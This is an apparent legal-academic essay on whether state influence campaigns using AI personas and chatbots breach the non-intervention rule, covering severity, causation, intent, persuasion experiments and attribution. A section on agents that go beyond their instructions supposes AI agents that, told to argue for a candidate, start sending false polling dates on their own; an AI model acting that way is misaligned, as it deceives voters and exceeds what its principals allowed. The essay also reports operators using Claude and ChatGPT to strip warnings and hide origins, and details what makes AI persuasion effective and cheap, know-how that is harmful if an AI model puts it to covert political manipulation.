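Some campaigns reach their audience but do too little damage to count as intervention. Germany says a cyber operation may be intervention if it is "comparable in scale and effect to coercion in non-cyber contexts". Lawyers use similar words to decide when a use of force is grave enough to be an armed attack. To apply Germany's test, one would ask whether the online operation is about as large and as harmful as an offline act that states accept as intervention.

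This works fairly well for hacking but less well for speech. Milanovic contrasts an attack on a single voting machine with one that substantially alters the count or suppresses turnout in key areas, and only the second looks like a serious loss of control. Germany can compare online incitement to riot with support for insurgents, but there is no agreed offline case of coercion by argument to compare with A's personas.

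*Disinformation in cyberspace principles of sovereignty and non-intervention under international law* (2025) discusses Operation Doppelgänger, a Russian disinformation campaign against European states that support Ukraine, and describes such operations as an irritant. An irritant would fall well short of Germany's threshold, which requires foreign conduct to have "manifestly bent" the target state's will.

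Several writers try to measure severity with the "consequentiality" test that Myres McDougal and Florentino Feliciano published in 1958. It considers how many values (roughly, interests such as security or self-government) the conduct affects, how important they are, how far it affects them, and how many people are affected. McDougal and Feliciano had actual harm in mind. Corn adapts the test to expected harm and suggests a sliding scale, so that a state needs to show less damage when the interest is more important. He would therefore tolerate less interference with elections than with most other matters.

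B has a strong initial case against A's personas under this test, because an election is about as important an interest as a state has and the accounts may reach a large share of the voters. The case is weaker on the extent of the effect, which may be small for each voter. Corn's sliding scale would partly offset that weakness, but he does not say by how much.

Smulders would also vary the threshold with the target state. She contrasts Russian disinformation in the 2017 European elections with Russia's repeated interference in African states that are still becoming democracies. Wealthier states can usually detect and discredit a campaign, so the same operation may do them less harm. This is a sensible account of harm, but it is open to Krass's objection, because a state that had invested in its defences would find it harder to prove intervention. Milanovic gives context a smaller role. He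 accepts that a threat may be severe for San Marino and trivial for the United States, but he does not accept that a state's ability to hold out shows that the harm was mild.

Smulders proposes weighing three factors together: a campaign's scale, intensity and magnitude; its tools and methods; and the state's intent. She thinks none of them can identify coercive disinformation alone. Under methods, she looks for false information (often AI-generated), coordinated spreading, anonymous operators and invented identities. She would presume coercion where these occur together.

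The fake video about James Talarico had all four features, and A's personas would have three if they kept to true arguments. But nearly every campaign that investigators have exposed has most of these features. They are good evidence of a covert operation but much weaker evidence of coercion. Writers who hold that deception is not coercion, such as Roscini, would reject the presumption altogether.

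Scale therefore has to be the main criterion for separating coercive campaigns from the rest, and Smulders expects most disinformation to fall below that threshold. She acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to assess significant effects, and calls this part of the test "lex ferenda [law as it ought to be] at best". Her list of methods is also a proposal, although she builds it from state practice and scholarship.

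Benincasa also urges governments to specify in their national positions which methods or effects make disinformation coercive. Germany and New Zealand already refer to scale or significant effects, which offers a starting point, but existing law has no agreed measure of either.

### Tracing the effect to the campaign

According to the CCDCOE's summary, the rule requires a causal link between the coercive act and an effect on the target state's affairs. Schmitt considers it unresolved whether the link must be direct.

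Milanovic and Schmitt give the example of a state that, during a pandemic, falsely announces that a hospital in another state has stopped admitting COVID-19 patients or that a testing site there has closed. Patients stay away, and the other government's plan for the pandemic breaks down. Milanovic and Schmitt regard this as coercive if the misinformation directly causes the failure and was designed to do so. The announcement interferes with the plan itself, much as a false polling date interferes with a vote.

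The causal chain is much longer when A's personas argue for a candidate. A voter has to see the posts, believe them, and vote differently because of them, and enough voters have to do so to change the result. If the winner's margin is 40,000 votes, B would have to show that the campaign persuaded more than 20,000 people to switch from one candidate to the other. Few governments could prove this, because the ballot is secret and those voters also heard from newspapers, parties and friends.

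B does not necessarily have to prove that the campaign had an effect. For Milanovic, the wrong is the interference itself, not the victim ending up with leaders the intervening state prefers. If failed attempts also count, proof of an actual effect cannot be a condition of every breach. Smulders therefore replaces proof of causation with foreseeability, and asks whether a campaign of that kind was likely to impair the state's freedom to decide. She adds that an army can withdraw, but the effects of disinformation are often partly irreversible because people may go on believing a false story after it is corrected.

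Foreseeability would also help courts account for falsehoods that chatbots pick up. Gemini and Copilot repeated the accusation against Talarico, though the operators may never have planned this. If a state floods the web with a story about which little else exists, it is increasingly predictable that chatbots will repeat it. A court that used Smulders's standard could count that repetition toward the campaign's scale, while one that required a direct link might not.

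### What AI records can show about purpose

In 1986 Nicaragua could point to many public statements by senior American officials explaining what they wanted. States that deny their influence campaigns make no such statements, so lawyers infer intent from the circumstances. Tsagourias suggests looking at the timing and intensity of an operation, the rivalry between the two states, and the interests it served. Wheatley argues that it is implausible for a state to spend so much and risk condemnation unless it wants to decide the vote. That inference is too strong, since some states may only want to cause confusion.

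AI systems can provide more direct evidence of intent, because operators have to tell a model what they want and the AI company may keep the instructions. A Russian operator told Claude to remove warnings that some claims were unverified, which shows that the operator knew the claims were doubtful. The users behind the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove signs that the writers were Russian, which shows that they intended to conceal this. Neither instruction shows that the users intended to coerce anyone.

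An instruction to write fifty posts in favour of a candidate proves only that the operator wanted to persuade people, but telling an AI to inform one party's supporters that the polls open a day later than they do would be nearly direct proof that the operator intended to stop them voting. A planning document can fall between the two. The Iranian user who wanted attachés to be "the director" of events abroad expressed a wish for control, but a court would need to know what the attachés were supposed to direct.

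Target lists help show which choice A wanted to influence. A list of undecided voters suggests persuasion, while a list of a rival's most loyal supporters, combined with messages about long queues at polling stations, suggests an attempt to keep them at home. The Emirati operator's files on members of the European Parliament would suggest an attempt to influence officials' decisions rather than an election.

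An A/B test, in which an operator shows two versions of a message to similar groups and keeps the one that works better, can reveal even more about intent. Keeping the version that gets more clicks shows that state A wants attention, but if A keeps the version that lowers turnout among its opponents, it is hard to believe that it wanted anything other than lower turnout. Once A has learned from the test that a message keeps one reader in fifty from voting, it also cannot plausibly claim that the effect was unforeseeable. But if the results show that the messages hardly worked, they may help A argue that the effect was not severe.

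Such records are limited evidence of a state's intent. Contractors exaggerate to impress clients, so a promise to "control" an election may be sales talk. Instructions also show only what the person who typed them wanted. Legally, a state has an intention when someone whose conduct is attributable to it has one, so B would have to connect the operator to A's government or find evidence that one of its officials shared the operator's purpose.

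### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Suppose that state A's intelligence service tells a group of AI agents to raise support for its preferred candidate by arguing with voters. The agents find that false polling dates affect the result more than arguments do, and they start sending false dates to the other candidate's supporters. Nobody in A's government asked for this. Even if the law attributes the agents' messages to A, it is unclear whether A intended to coerce anyone.

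Unlike Milanovic's runaway virus, which harmed a state in which A had no interest, the agents harmed the election that A was trying to influence. A chose the target and perhaps intended the result, but it did not intend the method. For governments that exclude persuasion from the rule, the method is what turns lawful influence into coercion, so A could argue that it never intended the unlawful part. Under Costa Rica's test, this argument would fail if the false dates had coercive effects.

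Intent would probably depend on A's instructions and its later behaviour. If A told the agents to win by any available means, it accepted the means they chose. If officials saw the false dates on a dashboard and let the agents continue, they intended the rest of the campaign, even if they had not intended this at the start. If the messages went on for weeks, New Zealand's willingness to infer intention from effects would help B.

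The hardest case is when A sets a broad goal, never checks the results and can honestly say that it did not know. In their positions, Germany, New Zealand and the Netherlands do not say whether recklessness, meaning that a state knowingly takes a serious risk, is enough. If only deliberate coercion counts, states have a reason to give vague instructions and keep no records. This is a good argument for including recklessness, but doing so would go beyond what those governments have written.

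### Influence that no state directs

AI systems can also influence politics abroad without any government trying to do so. Toma (2025), in *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, describes the case of TikTok before Kenya's 2022 elections. Mozilla Foundation researchers found more than 130 videos with ethnic hate speech and inflammatory content, with over four million views in total. They found that the platform's recommendation algorithm, which was built to hold people's attention, had spread the videos, and they found no foreign order behind this.

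Toma accepts that current law requires intent and a responsible state, so this was not unlawful intervention. He proposes a new legal category, "algorithmic foreign influence", which would cover measurable effects on another country's political debate without any foreign intent. It would lead to disclosure, audit and other duties for the companies that build or run the systems. He compares this to environmental law, which often makes polluters liable without proof of intent or negligence.

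Milanovic uses pollution to make the opposite point about the non-intervention rule, but the two views are compatible, because B can regulate a harmful import, or make its producer pay, without accusing the producer's government of coercion. Toma's proposal is stronger as a basis for regulating companies than as a new reading of the non-intervention rule. If influence without intent counted as intervention, the rule would have almost no limit, since foreign films, news agencies and translation software also shape what people in other countries think.

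In other cases the intention is clear but the actor is not a state. Bayer discusses a billionaire who tries to influence another country's politics by financing an extremist party there and spreading disinformation in its favour on his own social media platform. His conduct is intervention only if it is attributable to a state.

A chatbot that a company in A built and people in B use every day could fall into several of these categories. If its answers favour one side in B's politics only because of its training data, no state has acted. Even Costa Rica's test requires a state to cause the coercive effects.

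Suppose instead that A's law requires every chatbot built there to defend A's foreign policy, and the company exports the same model to B. A has now acted, but its purpose may have been to control what its own citizens read. If so, governments that require intent would treat the case like that of the malware that escaped and find that A has not intervened in B. Costa Rica's test would not rule out a claim, but B would still have to show that slanted answers coerce people who can ask another chatbot.

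If A secretly ordered the company to favour a candidate whenever users in B asked about the election, B could use the order to prove intent, but not to prove that the answers were coercive. A hidden slant makes users worse informed, and Corn would probably treat it as covert deception. On the narrower view of coercion, A would break the rule only if the chatbot took something away from voters, for example by giving one party's supporters the wrong polling date.

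## How far AI persuasion moves opinions and votes

A legal test that depends on a campaign's effect needs an estimate of how many votes AI persuasion can change. Threat reports offer little help because they mostly give view counts. Better evidence comes from randomized experiments that compare people who talk to a persuasive AI model with people who don't. In these, a chat of a few minutes usually changes opinions more than a political advertisement does. It is much less clear that a foreign state could change an election result this way, mainly because most voters would never have such a chat.

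### What makes a model persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 language models with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between the ratings, most talked to a model instructed to persuade them, for nine minutes on average, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions of the AI, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points towards the AI's side, compared with the control group.

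A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage for conversation with two different models. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that reading AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

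Giving the AI a participant's earlier answers, age, politics and similar details to personalise its messages raised their effect by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1. This is a reason to worry less about the tailored messages that concern Kilovaty.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training a model to persuade could matter more than its size. The researchers built a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies at each turn. With it, a small open-weight model shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, as much as a version of GPT-4o released in 2024. A state could run a model of that size on its own computers, out of reach of any AI company's safeguards.

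The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent as mostly accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instructing the model to concentrate on facts and evidence cut that share from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that an AI with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed, and would get about 30 per cent of its claims wrong.

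False claims do not seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. State A would therefore lose little persuasive power by keeping its personas truthful, and if it did, a legal test that required falsehood would not cover the campaign.

### Conversations about real candidates

Voters are harder to persuade in an election than on a single issue because many have already picked a side. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people in three countries to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study in *Nature*, put the effect on Americans' preference between Kamala Harris and Donald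 Trump at 2 to 3 points out of 100. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day.

| Election | Participants | Extra share choosing the candidate the AI supported |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 |
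| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These figures compare people whose AI argued for a candidate with people whose AI argued for the rival, so they combine the effects of two opposing AIs. A state that supported one candidate would get a smaller effect. Participants' support rose by 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre compared with their own answers before the chat. The American effects were probably smaller because opinions about Harris and Trump were already fixed. Vargiu and Nai report double-digit effects in Massachusetts on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs.

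The effects had faded when the researchers contacted the American participants again more than a month later. They estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained, or a quarter if everyone who did not reply had gone back to their old view. These estimates come from tracking each person's change over time. A direct comparison of the two groups gave weaker results, with no statistically significant difference in candidate preference. The pro-Harris group was still about 3 points more likely to choose Harris, but the effect on voting for Trump had vanished. Lin and colleagues argue, fairly, that a direct comparison is too weak to detect small lasting effects, but the one-third estimate is still less certain than the immediate results.

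The study's relevance to covert campaigns also depends on whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reported that they did. According to the study's supplement, however, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained in the debriefing that it had instructions to persuade. If the supplement is more accurate, the results are more relevant to hidden persuasion than the press summary suggests.

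### What a point on the scale means

A nine-point rise on a 100-point scale can change far more or far fewer than nine per cent of votes. Suppose every voter in B rates A's candidate from 0 to 100 and votes for him if the rating is above 50, and a campaign raises every rating by nine points. A voter who moves from 20 to 29 still votes against him, and one who moves from 70 to 79 was already voting for him. Only voters who started above 41 and no higher than 50 change sides. If most voters start near the two ends of the scale, hardly any votes change, but if a fifth start just below 50, far more than nine per cent could switch.

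An American experiment on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, shows how large the difference can be. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When they treated one question as a ballot, counting support as a yes vote and everything else as a no, the share of votes on the AI's side rose by 21 percentage points. Many Americans have no firm view on basic income, so a moderate shift in opinion was enough to change many of their votes.

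Shifts in opinion do not convert into votes at a fixed rate. Researchers often report both in percentage points, which makes them easy to confuse. For an election, stated vote choice is the more useful measure, although it is only what people say in a survey.

### Professional persuaders, petitions and time

States have always been able to pay people to argue for them, so the legal significance of AI depends partly on whether it is more persuasive than those people. Research published before the newest models suggested that it was not. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing messages written by models and by people, and found almost no difference in persuasiveness.

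*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result, based on 18,978 live conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Stronger models and longer conversations probably explain why the AI did better than in the earlier studies.

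The AI's advantage seems to have come from the length and speed of its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A's personas would face a similar limit, because people would suspect a supposed neighbour who wrote 300 words within a second. A would lose the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders but could still run thousands of personas that argue about as well as a champion debater.

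The same project provides the longest follow-up. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14 per cent remained. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign that starts six weeks before an election, as A's does, would therefore keep much more of its effect by polling day than one that starts a year ahead.

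No experiment described here observed how people actually voted. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, came closest by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. People who talked to a persuasive AI about a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than a control group in one study, and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, but these results suggest that a campaign could gain by getting its existing supporters to vote.

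### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built an AI assistant and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

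Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. The hidden version moved an estimated 1 per cent of votes on the ballot-style question, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a topic with many natural openings. After five weeks they added an economics story to users' daily news and suggested questions about money, but 40 per cent of the group still never heard the argument. The low number of mentions does not fully explain the result, because even people who heard the argument shifted their opinions by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did,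 and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This experiment closely resembles the case in which A secretly orders a company to slant its chatbot towards one side in B. It suggests that A would gain little unless it made the slant obvious. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, and Velez and colleagues did not train the models to be more persuasive, so a determined company could probably shift opinions more.

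A's personas fall somewhere between the two halves of the experiment. Unlike an assistant trying to hide its purpose, a persona can bring up the election as often as A wants. But nobody pays voters to reply, and they can ignore the persona.

### How many votes this could change

These results make it possible to estimate the effect of a campaign with an illustrative formula:

switched votes = voters × share reached × share switched × share lasting

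Suppose that 10 million people vote in B and A's personas have a real conversation with 5 per cent of them, or 500,000 people. If 3 per cent of those, or 15,000 people, change sides, and 40 per cent of the changes last until polling day, A's candidate gains 6,000 votes and the other candidate loses 6,000. The margin moves by 12,000 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. If A's candidate is one point behind, he needs 50,000 switched votes to draw level. At the same rates, A's personas would have to talk to about 42 per cent of all voters.

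The table changes the inputs to match published results. The last column gives the share of voters that A would have to reach to overturn a one-point margin.

| Case | Reached | Switched | Lasting | Votes switched | Margin moves by | Reach needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 3% | 40% | 6,000 | 0.12 points | 42% |
| American chat for Harris (Lin and colleagues) | 5% | 2.1% | 50% | 5,250 | 0.11 points | 48% |
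| Canadian chat for Poilievre (Lin and colleagues) | 5% | 7.2% | 40% | 14,400 | 0.29 points | 17% |
| Starting example after five to ten months (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5% | 3% | 14% | 2,100 | 0.04 points | Not possible |
| Open chat about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 5% | 21% | 40% | 42,000 | 0.84 points | 6% |
| Hidden persuasion by a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 50% | 1% | 100% | 50,000 | 1 point | 50% |

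Some of these inputs favour A. The American and Canadian figures include people who had not planned to vote for either main candidate, and persuading one of them moves the margin by one vote, not two. Lin and colleagues' follow-up covered the American participants but not the Canadian ones, so the Canadian row keeps the 40 per cent from the starting example.

The row on basic income suggests that a referendum on an unfamiliar question is much easier to influence than a presidential election. A would need to reach only 6 per cent of voters in the referendum, compared with nearly half in the American presidential election. Governments' lists of protected matters usually mention elections, but B may have more reason to worry about a referendum on something few people have thought about, such as a fisheries treaty.

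The hidden chatbot does well in the table despite its tiny effect per person because it reaches so many people. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used AI chatbots. The 1 per cent figure already includes users who never heard the argument, and the researchers measured it at the end of the eight weeks, so the formula needs no deduction for fading. But A would have to control every chatbot that people in B use, the true effect may be zero, and voters have firmer views about candidates than about basic income.

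For the personas, 5 per cent is ambitious. If each conversation lasted nine minutes, as in the British study, A would need 75,000 hours of voters' attention. Most documented campaigns got people to view posts, which takes far less attention. The language models could easily hold 500,000 conversations, so the limit is the number of people willing to have them.

Cost would probably not stop a government from using AI to persuade foreign voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, estimates that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter in the United States, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, persuading 50,000 voters would cost between $2.4 million and $3.7 million. Chen, Kalla and colleagues add that traditional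 campaigning is currently much easier to expand. That may be changing, as American campaigns are using AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). A foreign state with a stolen or purchased list of phone numbers could try the same.

### Why the real effect may be smaller

Participants in persuasion experiments are paid to give a chatbot several minutes of attention, which few voters would give a stranger online. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence outside the laboratory. Few people discuss politics with AI. About 0.5 per cent of Americans' conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The people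 who do raise politics are probably the most interested in it, and they tend to be the hardest to persuade.

Participants in these experiments also heard from one side at a time. In a real campaign, the other candidate's supporters respond, possibly with AI of their own. If both sides use equally good models and reach the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out. In B's election, A's opponents have a further advantage because they can campaign openly through parties, newspapers and neighbours.

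Exposing a campaign might also weaken it. In conversations about economic misconceptions, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026). Telling people only that AI wrote a message may do little, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels did not reduce messages' effect in earlier research. So A probably gains more by hiding that the accounts belong to a foreign government than by hiding that AI writes the messages, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

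### Why the real effect may be larger

The formula counts one conversation per person, but a persona can talk to the same person every evening, and repetition might build up an effect that a single survey cannot detect. The only long experiment, by Velez and colleagues, gives little support for this. They surveyed users every week and found no sign that the effect of hidden persuasion grew, and users who heard more than twice as many arguments moved no further. But a homework helper mentioning a policy in passing is weak evidence about the effect of weeks of conversation with a supposed friend, which none of these studies tested.

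If A's candidate trails by only 0.1 points, or 10,000 votes out of 10 million, he needs just over 5,000 voters to switch to him. The persuasion in the starting example, which seemed harmless at a one-point margin, would then decide the result.

AI persuasion can also affect an election through turnout. Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100. Among Harris supporters who were not already certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Harris AI ended about 5 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding gap among Trump supporters was about 4 points. In Canada the overall effect on supporters was not significant. A supporter who decides to vote changes the margin by one vote, while a voter who switches candidates changes it by two, but persuading someone to act on a view she already holds may be easier than changing that view.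 The petition experiment also suggests this.

The formula also leaves out distrust. A campaign like Storm-1516's in Germany could weaken trust in institutions without changing any votes. These experiments measured support for candidates and policies, so they don't show how many people an AI could convince that the vote count was rigged. Loss of public trust matters under Germany's 2021 position, and it is the effect with the least evidence.

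### What this means for a test based on effect

The experiments confirm how hard it would be for B to prove that a campaign changed votes. Velez and colleagues had a randomly chosen control group and complete records of what the chatbot wrote, yet their estimate of 1 percentage point had a margin of error of nearly 3 points. A court would have a single election and no control group, so it could not detect a shift of 0.12 points, even if that shift decided the result.

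Requiring a changed result would also make legality depend on how close the race is, which A does not control. If A used the same personas and instructions and switched the same 6,000 votes, it would break the rule in a very close race but not in a landslide. Krass's objection applies here too, and it favours Smulders's foreseeability test.

Experiments can help a court apply that test if B can show how many voters talked with the AI, which platform records might establish. The court could then apply the published results to that number, though they vary widely. For 500,000 conversations, the table gives between 2,100 and 42,000 switched votes.

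The figures are therefore more useful for ruling out a large effect than for proving one. If A's personas held conversations with only 30,000 voters, even the highest switching rate in the table, with no fading, would produce only 6,300 switched votes, too few to overturn a one-point margin. A court would not need to know what any voter thought to reject a claim that such a campaign decided the election. If there were records of four million conversations, A could hardly argue that it could not have foreseen an effect on the result.

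A large effect would not settle whether the campaign was coercive, because a candidate's own chatbot could change as many votes with the same arguments. These estimates do not cover false polling dates, which can keep people from voting without changing their opinions and only have to be believed until the polls close.

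## Attributing a campaign to a state

Even if B proves that the AI personas were coercive, it has no claim against A unless the law treats the campaign as A's own conduct. Attribution is easy in the original example because A's intelligence service runs the accounts itself. A more careful government would pay a company, which would rent a language model from an AI firm, use it to run agents, and pay influencers in B to repeat what the agents post. Attribution gets harder with each step away from the government, and it can fail even when most observers are sure who is behind the campaign.

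### Identifying an operator and blaming a state

"Attribution" can mean that investigators have traced accounts to an operator, that a government has publicly blamed another state, or that the operator's conduct legally counts as that state's own. Only the legal meaning matters for a legal claim, but people often mistake the other two for it.

The Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger, which copied the websites of newspapers such as *The Washington Post*, shows how technical findings and political accusations differ from legal attribution. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), the French agency Viginum reported in July 2023 that the fake sites used the same source code as the real ones and that more than 160 Facebook pages had promoted the campaign. In the same month the European Union imposed sanctions on seven people and five organisations,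 and stated that "government bodies or bodies affiliated to the Russian State" had taken part. Viginum had identified the campaign's methods. The EU had made a political accusation, and its term "affiliated" is not a legal test for attributing conduct to a state.

In an affidavit asking an American court for permission to seize 32 web domains, an FBI agent alleged that three Russian companies had worked "under the direction and control" of Russia's Presidential Administration. Those words nearly match the international rule for attributing a private group's conduct to a state. But the agent was applying American laws on money laundering, sanctions and trademarks, and had to show only probable cause, which is far less than an international court would require.

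Governments rarely go further than attribution. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven cyber operations that governments had attributed to states. The technical evidence was comparatively strong in all of them, but almost no legal consequences or compensation followed.

### The Commission's rules

The legal tests for attribution are in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drafted by the International Law Commission. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept them as a statement of customary law. The tests determine whether conduct is attributable to a state, while other rules determine whether that conduct was unlawful.

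Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, from a ministry to a city police department, is an act of the state. Article 7 makes the state responsible even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers shot a French national after failing to extort money from him, and arbitrators held Mexico responsible because the men had used their status as officers. For the same reason, A could not defend itself by proving that a rogue colonel had launched the personas.

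Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that a state's law empowers to exercise public authority. The standard example is a private railway company whose guards have police powers. The state is responsible for how they make arrests, but not for how the company sells tickets. Influence contractors rarely qualify, because writing posts for a client is an ordinary commercial service. If A's law allowed a contractor to order platforms to delete posts, Article 5 might cover the deletions, but it would not cover the contractor's fake accounts abroad.

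The law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company exercises public authority or the government uses its control to achieve a particular result. B would therefore need to prove more than ownership to make A responsible for a campaign by A's state broadcaster.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice held that it had become an act of Iran. Governments that run covert campaigns normally deny them, so Article 11 will seldom help attribute one. A's president would not adopt the personas' posts merely by saying that she enjoyed them.

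Most influence contractors therefore fall under Article 8, which applies to private people or groups who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that B complains about, so general influence over a company does not count.

### How much control is enough

The Court developed the effective control test in the Nicaragua case. It held that American help to the contras, including money, training and the choice of targets, was not enough to make their crimes American acts, even if that help was decisive. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the crimes took place.

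A less famous finding in the same judgment fits contractors better. The CIA had also paid operatives from other Latin American countries, who mined Nicaragua's harbours on American instructions and under American supervision. The Court held the United States responsible for the mining.

In *Tadić* (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, overall control. Under this test, the state had to help plan and supervise an armed group's operations as well as finance and equip it, but did not have to direct each operation. Nicaragua might well have won more of its case under this test. However, the tribunal was deciding whether a war was international for the purposes of a criminal trial. It also designed the test for organised armed groups and still required specific instructions for individuals and loosely organised groups.

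The International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The Court was deciding whether Serbia was responsible for the massacre that Bosnian Serb forces carried out at Srebrenica in 1995, and held that the test stretched the link between a state and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". B will therefore probably have to prove instructions or effective control.

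Proving that A directed a contractor may be easier than proving that the United States directed the contras. The contras were fighting their own war, and the question was whether the United States had directed particular killings that it may not have wanted. A contractor runs a campaign because a client ordered it, and B's complaint is about the campaign itself. If A ordered the campaign, B does not need to show that an official approved every post.

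### The Social Design Agency and GoLaxy

The evidence against Russia's Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations company, is unusually detailed. Its founder, Ilya Gambashidze, kept notes on at least 20 meetings of the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. An FBI agent concluded that the "SVK" in the notes was Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. According to the notes, SVK judged proposed themes and told the group to create a "nuclear psychosis". At a meeting in July 2022 the participants decided to concentrate on Germany, and later that month a woman the agent identified as a Kremlin official asked for websites aimed at Germans. OSW, a Polish research centre, says the campaign had strictly defined objectives, rules of procedure and performance evaluation.

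These details would probably satisfy Article 8, because officials chose the country, approved the message and ordered the means. Russia's lawyers could reply that contractors exaggerate their access to powerful clients, and that the FBI had to infer who the initials and first names referred to. The agency's project proposals are weaker evidence than the meeting notes, since a proposal shows what a company offered to do, not what the government accepted.

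Leaked files from the agency may also be relevant to Storm-1516, which Germany linked to Russian military intelligence. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, published in the newsletter gnidaproject, interprets the files as evidence that the group coordinated with the Presidential Administration. Which of the two directed the group makes little legal difference, because both are organs of Russia.

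The case against China over GoLaxy, a Beijing company, is much weaker. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), which draws on the company's leaked documents, reports that GoLaxy builds profiles of individuals from social media data and then tries to influence them through adaptable AI personas. Researchers reported in a Salt Lake Tribune (2025) essay that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. A research institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and one of the institute's deputy directors has chaired it.

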